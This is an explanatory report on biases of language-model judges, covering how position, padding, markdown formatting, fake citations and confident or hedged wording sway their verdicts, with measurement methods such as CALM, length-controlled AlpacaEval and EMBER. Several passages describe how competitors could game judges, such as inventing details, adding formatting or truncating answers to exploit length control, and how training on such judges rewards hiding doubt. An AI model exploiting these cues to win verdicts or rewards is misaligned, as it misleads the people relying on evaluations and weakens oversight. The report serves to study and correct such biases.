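# Biases of language-model judges toward confident, fluent and lengthy answers

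## What is a language-model judge, and how is its bias measured?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Developers use these judges when human graders would be too slow or expensive and no simple program can check the work. A judge may rank chatbots, supply the reward for training a new model, or pick among candidate answers or proposals. Its verdicts may depend on how an answer looks as well as on whether it is right. If padding, a firm tone or an invented reference can sway the judge, a competitor can win with claims it cannot support.

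The case for using language-model judges rests on their agreement with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The researchers also described several biases, and others have since described more.

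### What a judge receives and returns

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains an instruction, the user's question and two answers marked A and B. The judge returns the letter of the answer it prefers, usually after a short explanation. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains a single answer and the judge returns a number, for example from 1 to 10.

Ranking many models by comparing every pair takes a lot of judging, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still not prefer the higher-scored one in a direct comparison. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z.

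A judge may also receive a reference, which is a correct answer to compare with. A reference-free judge has to know or work out the correct answer itself. In a small test on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. The failures fell to 6 when they told it to reason step by step first, and to 3 when they gave it a reference. Some failures were on elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, so the wrong answers it was shown had misled it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

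Language-model judges were first used to rank models, and *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes how their use spread to training and other applications. In training, the judge's preference or score becomes the reward. Pairwise verdicts are mostly used to collect preferences, while pointwise scores suit reward modelling and grading against a rubric, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains. After training, the judge can choose among several answers from one system or proposals from several agents. An occasional mistake does the least damage in a ranking, which averages thousands of comparisons, and more when a single verdict sets the reward or decides which answer is kept.

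In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a new kind of judge called a typed decision model. It returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and writes no text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares 14 such models as judges, including for choosing the best of several candidates. Most of them are ordinary language models that developers have fine-tuned to output probabilities, so they may well inherit the biases of language-model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) puts the typical cost of a 2026 language-model judge at 37 times that of a typed decision model.

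### When a preference is a bias

A judge is biased when its verdict changes with a cue that is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Such cues include padding, fake citations, the order of the answers, and the name of the model that supposedly wrote one of them.

A judge that often picks answers with some feature is not necessarily biased toward that feature. A longer answer may deserve to win because it covers a case that the shorter one leaves out. Counting how often such answers win does not separate bias from sound judgment. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measures verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. A flawless judge would score above zero if the longer answers in the test set were better on average.

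*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in causal terms for reward models, which are language models that output a single score. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change on average if one altered only the feature being studied. The naive method instead takes the average score of answers with the feature and subtracts the average score of answers without it. If unhappy reviews in the data also contain more typos, that difference mixes the effect of tone with the effect of typos.

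*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead treats each bias as miscalibration on an identifiable group of answers. For example, a judge may be overconfident that people will prefer answers from its own model family. This definition allows many groups to be corrected for at once. But it measures bias against human preference, so a judge that accurately reproduced a human preference for padding would count as unbiased. The causal definition is more useful for deciding whether an unsupported claim can win.

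### The perturbation method

Researchers estimate that causal effect by altering one thing in a prompt and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called CALM that applies this method to twelve biases.

1. Take a question with two answers, one of which counts as the better. In one of CALM's maths items, a pen turns out to cost a dollar. Both answers get there, the better one in plain sentences and the worse one in rambling slang.
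2. Send the prompt to the judge and record its verdict, y.
3. Send exactly the same prompt again and record the verdict, y′. This shows how often the judge changes its verdict for no reason.
4. Add the cue to an answer or to the instruction, leaving the correctness of both answers alone, and record the new verdict, ŷ.
5. Repeat over many items and count how often ŷ differs from y.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the cues that depend on an answer's content. It padded an answer without adding information, changed its tone, added an invented citation, or damaged its reasoning while keeping the conclusion. Other cues follow a fixed template, such as swapping the two answers or appending a sentence that says 90% of people prefer Assistant B or that Assistant A loves pasta.

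Ye and colleagues ran CALM on six judges from 2024. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of its twelve tests on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models. They dropped the other three because those tests concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, which typed decision models don't write. Two of the language-model judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, came from the original benchmark. The other five were 2026 models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge received 13,251 prompts with a cue and 972 original prompts, the latter twice.

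They also repaired parts of the benchmark. CALM's released data always shows the better answer first, which makes a judge that favors the first answer look accurate, so they shuffled the order. Most of the released citations belonged to other questions, so they generated new ones.

### Robustness, consistency and excess

CALM reports two rates. The robustness rate, RR, is the share of verdicts that survive the cue. The consistency rate, CR, is the share that survive a plain repetition:

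RR = (prompts with ŷ = y) ÷ (all prompts)

CR = (prompts with y′ = y) ÷ (all prompts)

On its own RR is misleading, because an erratic judge changes many verdicts whatever one does to the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other and call the result the excess:

E = CR − RR

Suppose CR is 0.96 and RR is 0.84. With the cue, 16 of every 100 verdicts change, but 4 would have changed without it, so the excess is 0.12, or 12 verdicts per 100. This correction can change which model looks more robust. The typical typed decision model looks more robust than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by RR, but in only three when measured by the excess.

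If chance changes verdicts as often on the prompts with the cue as on the repeated ones, the excess can understate a bias but does not overstate it. Let q be the share of verdicts that the cue changes, r the share that chance changes, and s the share that both change. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice returns to its original value. The observed share of changes is therefore q + r − 2s, and subtracting r leaves the excess, E = q − 2s, which cannot exceed q. If chance and the cue act independently, E equals q × (2CR − 1). In the example, the true effect q would then be about 0.13, compared with an excess of 0.12. The difference is larger for less consistent judges.

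In one test, the better answer's reasoning has been badly damaged, so the verdict should change, unlike in the other tests. The bias is therefore the share of verdicts that do not change, and the formula becomes E = RR + CR − 1.

A large experiment will find statistically significant effects that are too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts per 100. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 showed a significant excess, but only 43 met this stricter rule. They acknowledge that the threshold is a judgment call, but it is better than counting anything above zero.

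### Which answer carries the cue

A judge is biased if it favors or penalizes answers for having a cue. Favoring the cue causes mistakes when the worse answer has it, and penalizing the cue causes mistakes when the better answer has it. When the worse answer has the cue, a judge that penalizes it looks accurate despite its bias.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which answer contains a fake citation. The typical typed decision model picked the better answer in 66% of cases on the original prompts. Its accuracy rose to 81% when a fake citation was added to the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was added to the better one. The model tended to avoid the answer with the citation in both cases, so the increase did not reflect better judgment.

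CALM pads the worse answer, and its published example of a fake citation also adds the citation to the worse answer. This made sense when everyone expected judges to favor padding and citations. If a judge penalizes them instead, these tests will miss the bias or even show an improvement, so Lukassen and colleagues added tests that put padding and citations on the better answer.

### Limits of the method

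The method assumes that the rewrite changes only the cue, but language models can make other changes too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o corrects typos nearly every time it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. They therefore rewrite each text twice, for example from cheerful to gloomy and back to cheerful, and compare the two rewrites, which have both lost their typos. This works if the side effects simply add to the score and do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. CALM and its 2026 extension compare a rewrite with the original, so their results for padding and tone may include side effects. For example, an angry rewrite that begins "Do I have to spell it out for you?" differs from the original in helpfulness as well as tone, and a judge could fairly mark it down.

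The label "better" is also unreliable in half of the data. For the factual questions, GPT-4-Turbo generated one clear answer and one deliberately muddled one. For the other 439 questions, "better" means only that a public training dataset lists the answer as preferred. One item asks for a translation of a Turkish sentence that begins "My purpose here". The preferred answer has "The purpose here", while the rejected one translates the phrase correctly. Labels like this help to explain why the 2026 language-model judges reach 94 to 98% accuracy on the factual set and only 72 to 80% on the other. They weaken any claim that a cue helped or hurt accuracy, but they do not affect RR, CR and the excess in the same way, because those measures compare a judge with itself.

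All of these tests are pairwise. A judge that scores single answers could behave differently.

### Position bias, then and now

Position bias is the tendency to prefer an answer for its place in the prompt. Researchers can measure it by swapping the two answers, which, unlike rewriting them, leaves their wording unchanged. It is also the best-documented bias of the early judges. When Zheng and colleagues swapped pairs of similar answers in 2023, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. This was a hard test because the same model had written both answers, and position bias is strongest when answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

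Lukassen and colleagues measured an excess for position of 37 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for each of the five judges from 2026.

That is a steep fall, though the two older models make it look somewhat steeper. Subtracting the rates that Ye and colleagues published in 2024 gives an excess of about 34 for ChatGPT and 15 for GPT-4o, but only 8 for Claude 3.5 and 4 for GPT-4-Turbo. Some 2024 judges were therefore already close to the level of current ones. The intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 also extend up to 10 and 9, so these two models could still have a modest bias.

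Nor has the bias gone everywhere. All eight typed decision models show it, with an excess between 8 and 24, although the prompt tells them to ignore the order. Among language-model judges it depends heavily on the model:

- In *Reliability without Validity*, the share of wins for the answer in one position strays from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.
- *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries in which the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5 was sensitive to order. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no net preference.
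- On one set of long texts, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after a swap in 78.7% of pairs, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).
- Three smaller judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did so in 25 to 76% of pairs.

In pointwise judging, the order of the score options in the prompt may affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each position. The correction for pairwise judging is simpler. The judge compares the answers in both orders and, as Zheng and colleagues proposed, an answer is declared the winner only if it wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments.

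A finding about judges from 2023 or 2024 therefore needs rechecking on the model in use, and the recheck may find a different bias, not just a weaker one. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five of the 2026 judges penalize them.

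## Do judges still prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers?

Judges from 2023 and 2024 usually preferred the longer of two answers. Judges from 2026 no longer reward padding and often penalize it, but extra information can still lead them to favor an answer, even a wrong one. Most judges from 2025 also strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and bold type.

These findings concern three different changes to an answer. Padding repeats what the answer already says. Elaboration adds steps, cases or explanations, which may improve the answer. Formatting changes only the layout. Many early studies measured only word count, which doesn't distinguish padding from elaboration.

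### Longer answers won in 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues described a preference for long answers, among other biases, in 2023. Later that year, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 for this preference. Vicuna, an open chat model, wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large enough. The prompts all came from a "creative" category, because answers in the other categories varied too little in length and GPT-4 judged them poorly. The researchers acknowledged that Vicuna's longer answers may simply have been better.

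People also lean toward longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and model judgments of answers in several languages. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, the model judge chose it about 60% of the time, and human annotators favored length slightly more. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that very long answers contained gibberish, because the models that wrote them were weak in some of the languages.

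One explanation is that judges were mostly rewarding elaboration. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that split a model's win rate into a part independent of length and a part that depends on how much information the answers contain. Longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. But extra information helps the reader only if it is true, and the same review describes a finding that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

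### Length-controlled win rates

Whatever its cause, the preference was easy to exploit. AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, gives each model 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the new model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data showed a similar preference.

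In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could raise its score by writing more. They asked each model to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, well above the 15.8% that an older version of GPT-4 scored with its standard answers.

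Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ ÷ σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

- The first term compares the general strength of the model, θₘ, with that of the baseline, θ_b.
- The second term is the effect of length. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
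- The third term allows for the instruction. γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the two ψ values give its effect on each model.

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. After fitting the regression, the researchers set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the result over all instructions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

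Removing the length term gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ is 1, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term it is 40%, so the model looked stronger than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

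The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to exploit through length. The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The older GPT-4 gained 20 places on the leaderboard, while an open model whose answers were more than twice as long lost eight. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

Agreement also improved with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is not conclusive (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the judge valued length more than the Arena's users did, although those users may also have been swayed by appearances.

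A developer could exploit length control by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ, the regression's weight on length, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. They also tried dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference. That method resisted the attack better, but it agreed slightly less with the human ranking (0.96) and was easier to exploit by asking the model for more or less detail.

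The method adjusts an average over hundreds of comparisons, so it cannot correct a single verdict. It also discounts useful elaboration along with padding, because it compares models as if they had written equally long answers. The regression estimates φ from the data rather than assuming that judges like length, so φ would be negative for a judge that penalized long answers.

### The judges of 2026 penalize padding

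Lukassen and colleagues tested padding much more directly. They took 500 of their maths and science pairs, each containing a clear answer and a muddled but equally correct one, and tested each pair with redundant sentences added to one of the two answers. In the item about the price of a pen, the padded version of the clear answer ends with "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1."

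The judges' prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer. The excess, in parentheses, is the number of verdicts per 100 that changed with padding, beyond those expected to change by chance.

| Judge | No padding | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% (16) | 95% (7) |
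| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% (2) | 95% (4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% (3) | 75% (19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% (1) | 85% (14) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% (1) | 85% (13) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% (0) | 87% (10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% (1) | 81% (17) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it was padded, in both tests. GPT-4o's verdicts hardly changed. All five judges from 2026 chose the better answer less often when it was padded, which lowered their accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points. Padding the worse answer made little difference to their verdicts because they already rejected it in at least 94% of pairs, so a penalty for padding could change few of them.

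The penalty is partly justified. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers under instructions that listed concise language as one mark of a better answer. Padding the better answer therefore removes part of what made it better, so the fall in accuracy probably overstates the judges' error. Still, the judges often preferred a muddled answer to a clear one that repeated itself. A competitor facing one of these judges has little to gain from padding and can lose by padding a good answer.

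Typed decision models vary more. Jev, Kev and D1 penalize padding on the better answer strongly enough to count as biased, with excesses of 9, 9 and 14 respectively. Clef Flash, a new judge, still rewards padding. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 97% when the better answer was padded.

### The judges of 2025 disagreed about length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges between April and June 2025, when GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were the only models in the previous table that existed. It used 50 questions, ten each from maths, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178. The expansions were supposed to add detail and explanation but no new facts, so Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict.

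The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer). Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) and GPT-4o (−0.04) did not.

Fifty pairs are enough to show that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer longer answers, but not that Claude prefers shorter ones. Claude's score of −0.12 means that the shorter answer won six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily happen by chance unless Claude called about four pairs in five a tie. Its score also rose to +0.06 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step. These scores contradict one of the paper's main claims, that all five judges prefer conciseness.

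In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so the scores reflect a preference for longer answers in general rather than for added filler alone.

Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognize when a longer answer was better. For 25 more pairs, he cut thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. A judge that preferred any longer answer would do the same, so we can conclude little about Llama or Gemini from this result. But GPT-4o and Claude did not favor the expansions, so the result does show that they gave credit for completeness.

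GPT-4o is the only judge in both studies, and it was close to neutral in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored longer answers, but Gemini 3.8 Flash penalized padding. Google's models may have changed, but the studies also used different tests. Soumik's expansions added explanation, while Lukassen and colleagues used padding that was meant to be redundant. Soumik also compared each answer with a longer version of itself, so a slight preference for length was enough to decide the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues compared answers that differed clearly in quality, so a slight preference for length could have gone unnoticed. The reversal is therefore well supported for redundant padding but not for length in general.

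### Elaboration can help a wrong answer

A more useful test for competitions is whether length makes a judge choose the wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, defines length bias in this way:

Length bias = (accuracy when the preferred answer is longer) − (accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter)

Here the "preferred answer" is the one the dataset lists as better. A judge that ignores length should score near zero if the two groups of questions are equally hard.

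The study separately measures judges' preference for more informative answers. In one dataset, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. With that share raised to 50%, they did only slightly better than chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data, close to the judges' actual results. Such a judge looks competent as long as informative answers are usually correct, but a competitor could win by inventing details.

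By contrast, four of the five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) favoured concise answers. A language model rewrote solutions to grade-school maths problems at two to three times their length, adding explanation but keeping the same final answer. The four models were more accurate when the correct solution was the concise one, and their length bias by the formula above ranged from about −8 to −25 percentage points. The fifth, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution in 83.7% of cases when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a bias of about +34 points. The rewrites were meant to elaborate, but a maths solution that already contains every step leaves little to add, so some of the extra text may have acted as padding.

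An elaborate style may also matter more than length. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Jev did not prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the answer it should have rejected was written more elaborately.

Judges that evaluate speech may still prefer longer answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested favored the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equal. GPT-4o-Audio nevertheless ranked the competing systems well, with a correlation above 0.9, because its bias mostly affected close pairs and did not favor any particular system. The reversal found in 2026 concerns only written answers, so it may not extend to speech.

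### Formatting had a larger effect than length

Soumik also tested formatting on the same 50 questions. Each pair gave the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a markup language for headings, lists and bold type. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second position could not explain the result. On the same scale as before, a judge that always chooses markdown scores +1.

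| Judge | All topics | Maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges clearly favored markdown. For every judge except Llama, markdown had a larger effect than length. For most judges, the effect of markdown was also much stronger in maths than in creative writing. Lists and headings may make a technical answer easier to follow, which would justify some of this preference.

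To find out whether readers share the judges' preference for markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred markdown in 57% of their choices. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Unlike the two people, Llama and GPT-4o sometimes declared a tie. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time and GPT-4o 57%, the same as the two people.

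The human sample is very small. One annotator preferred markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed on only 53%, barely more than chance. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 points either way, so the human preference could be as high as 70%. Even that would be below the rates of all four judges that favored markdown, and far below those of the two Gemini models. Other readers may care more about layout, though. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models.

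Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their results cannot show whether the judges of 2026 have also stopped preferring heavily formatted answers. If judges still prefer them, formatting is now a better way than padding to improve a weak answer's chances, because adding headings and bullet points takes almost no effort and requires no evidence.

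## Do judges reward confident wording and penalise admitted doubt?

Judges from 2023 and 2024 often marked down correct answers that admitted doubt. But a plain statement also did better than the same statement with "I am certain" added. Later experiments suggest that confident wording matters most when the judge rates two answers as equally correct. A judge that can identify the right answer rarely prefers a confident wrong one.

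Epistemic markers are phrases, such as "I am certain", "probably" and "I'm not sure", that show how far to trust a claim without changing the claim itself. "The capital is Canberra" and "I think the capital is Canberra" give the same answer, so a judge that checks only correctness should accept both.

Many developers want models to admit doubt so that readers know when an answer is a guess and can check it. But if a judge treats doubt as a sign of a poor answer, it will rank an admitted guess below the same guess stated as fact, and training on its verdicts will reward models for hiding doubt.

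### A doubt marker could turn a correct answer into a wrong one

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, introduced EMBER, the first systematic test of whether judges penalise admitted doubt. They used the 20 certainty markers and 20 doubt markers that language models produce most often, and sampled each according to its frequency. GPT-4o added the markers to existing answers, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

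One half of EMBER tests pointwise judging, in which the judge receives a question, a reference and one answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. It contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing chatbot, and each answer comes in three versions: plain, with a certainty marker and with a doubt marker. The markers should be easy to ignore here, because the judge only has to compare the answer with the reference.

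The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | Plain | Certainty marker | Doubt marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Adding doubt to these answers changed 47% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts and 20% of GPT-4o's, but only 3 to 9% of the other three judges' verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. The penalty was smaller on New Bing's correct answers, where GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

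EMBER does not send the plain prompts twice, so we cannot subtract the changes that happen by chance. But chance should change about as many verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" as the other way. On GPT-4's correct answers, 19.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts changed to "incorrect" and 0.4% changed to "correct", so chance cannot explain the result.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust. That fits the two Llama models, but on these answers GPT-4o changed more than twice as many verdicts as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

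Llama-3-8B also rejected 87% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, compared with 47% when they were plain. It rejected more of the correct answers too, so the increase does not reflect better judgment.

Some of the penalty may be fair, because some of the doubt markers do more than lower the stated confidence. A strict reader could take "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" as refusals to answer, and "seems unlikely" can reverse a claim. Together, these three phrases make up about a fifth of the sample.

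### Plain statements beat emphatic ones

The other half of EMBER tests pairwise judging on 823 instructions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Each answer can be worded plainly, with certainty or with doubt, which gives nine combinations. The judges received no reference answer and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the correct answer in four of these combinations.

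| Judge | Both plain | Correct doubtful, wrong plain | Correct doubtful, wrong certain | Correct certain, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered the judges' accuracy by 5 to 30 percentage points. With this change, Llama-3-8B chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

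Adding expressions of certainty to the correct answer also lowered accuracy, by 2 to 10 points. When the correct answer expressed doubt, every judge chose the wrong answer more often if it was stated plainly than if it claimed to be certain. Awkward wording may partly explain these results. For example, one of EMBER's correct answers states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

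Warning the judge that the markers might be deceptive, or asking it to reason step by step, reduced the markers' effect but did not remove it.

Lee and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which both answers, one or neither might be correct. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When expressions of doubt were added only to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%. This drop of 36 points is more than twice the drop with the same judge when one answer was always correct and the other always wrong.

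### People with an answer key ignored the markers

Lee and colleagues also tested whether people mark down doubtful answers, since the language-model judges might only be reproducing a human preference. Three people judged the plain versions of 100 of the factual answers, three judged the certain versions and three the doubtful ones. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively, so the markers made practically no difference.

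These people could see the reference, just as the judges could. The comparison is therefore fair, but it is weak evidence about readers who cannot check an answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studies such readers and concludes that they trust overconfident answers too much.

The same study shows that models hedge more in some languages than in others. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's epistemic markers expressed doubt, while in Mandarin 80% expressed certainty. A judge that penalized doubt would tend to mark the Japanese answers lower even if they were just as accurate.

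### The penalty disappeared in a repaired benchmark

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to extend EMBER's finding to several languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. They wrote every answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with both an assertive version and one hedged with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" in each language. This gives 5,120 items. The only judge is GPT-4o-mini, and it always receives a reference.

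In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the correct answers when they were assertive but only 60% when they were hedged, which seemed to confirm the penalty. The researchers then read the errors and found that some templates, especially in Hindi, were so unnatural or ambiguous that the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added quality checks and ran the full benchmark.

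The gap between assertive and hedged answers disappeared, with GPT-4o-mini accepting 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in 5,120 judgments, none of which the researchers attribute to hedging. Seven came from a question where the benchmark counts "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, too few to support much. The judge accepted 19 in one style and 12 in the other. The full benchmark also has far more questions than the pilot, so we cannot tell how much of the gap the faulty templates caused. The final result does show that a judge with a reference can ignore a mild hedge in a short answer.

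This does not refute EMBER. The two benchmarks used different judges, and some of EMBER's markers come close to withdrawing the answer, which "I think" and "probably" do not. But Datta and Baitalik give good reason to suspect that a large penalty may come partly from how researchers inserted the doubt.

### Why confidence acts as a tie-breaker

The pairwise results were very different. GPT-4o-mini again received the reference and had to pick the more correct of two answers or declare a tie.

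| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

In Datta and Baitalik's tests, the judge accepted nearly every correct hedged answer when grading it alone, but never preferred one to an equally correct assertive answer. It chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only two of 1,280 pairs. Datta and Baitalik therefore call confidence a tie-breaker that decides the verdict only when the two answers don't differ in correctness.

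The judge could declare a tie and did so in 89% of the pairs where both answers were wrong, but it almost always picked a winner when both were correct. The researchers suggest that a short assertive answer may look more like the reference answer, so they do not claim that judges dislike hedging in general.

There is also a case for preferring the confident answer, because someone who is sure and right is more useful than someone who is unsure and right. The Brier score, a standard way to grade stated probabilities, captures this. If p is the stated probability of being right, the penalty is:

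Penalty = (1 − p)² if the claim is correct, and p² if it is wrong

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a correct claim is 0.0025 when it is stated with 95% confidence and 0.16 when it is stated with 60%. For a wrong claim, the penalties are about 0.90 and 0.36. A judge following this standard should prefer the assertive answer when both are correct and the hedged answer when both are wrong.

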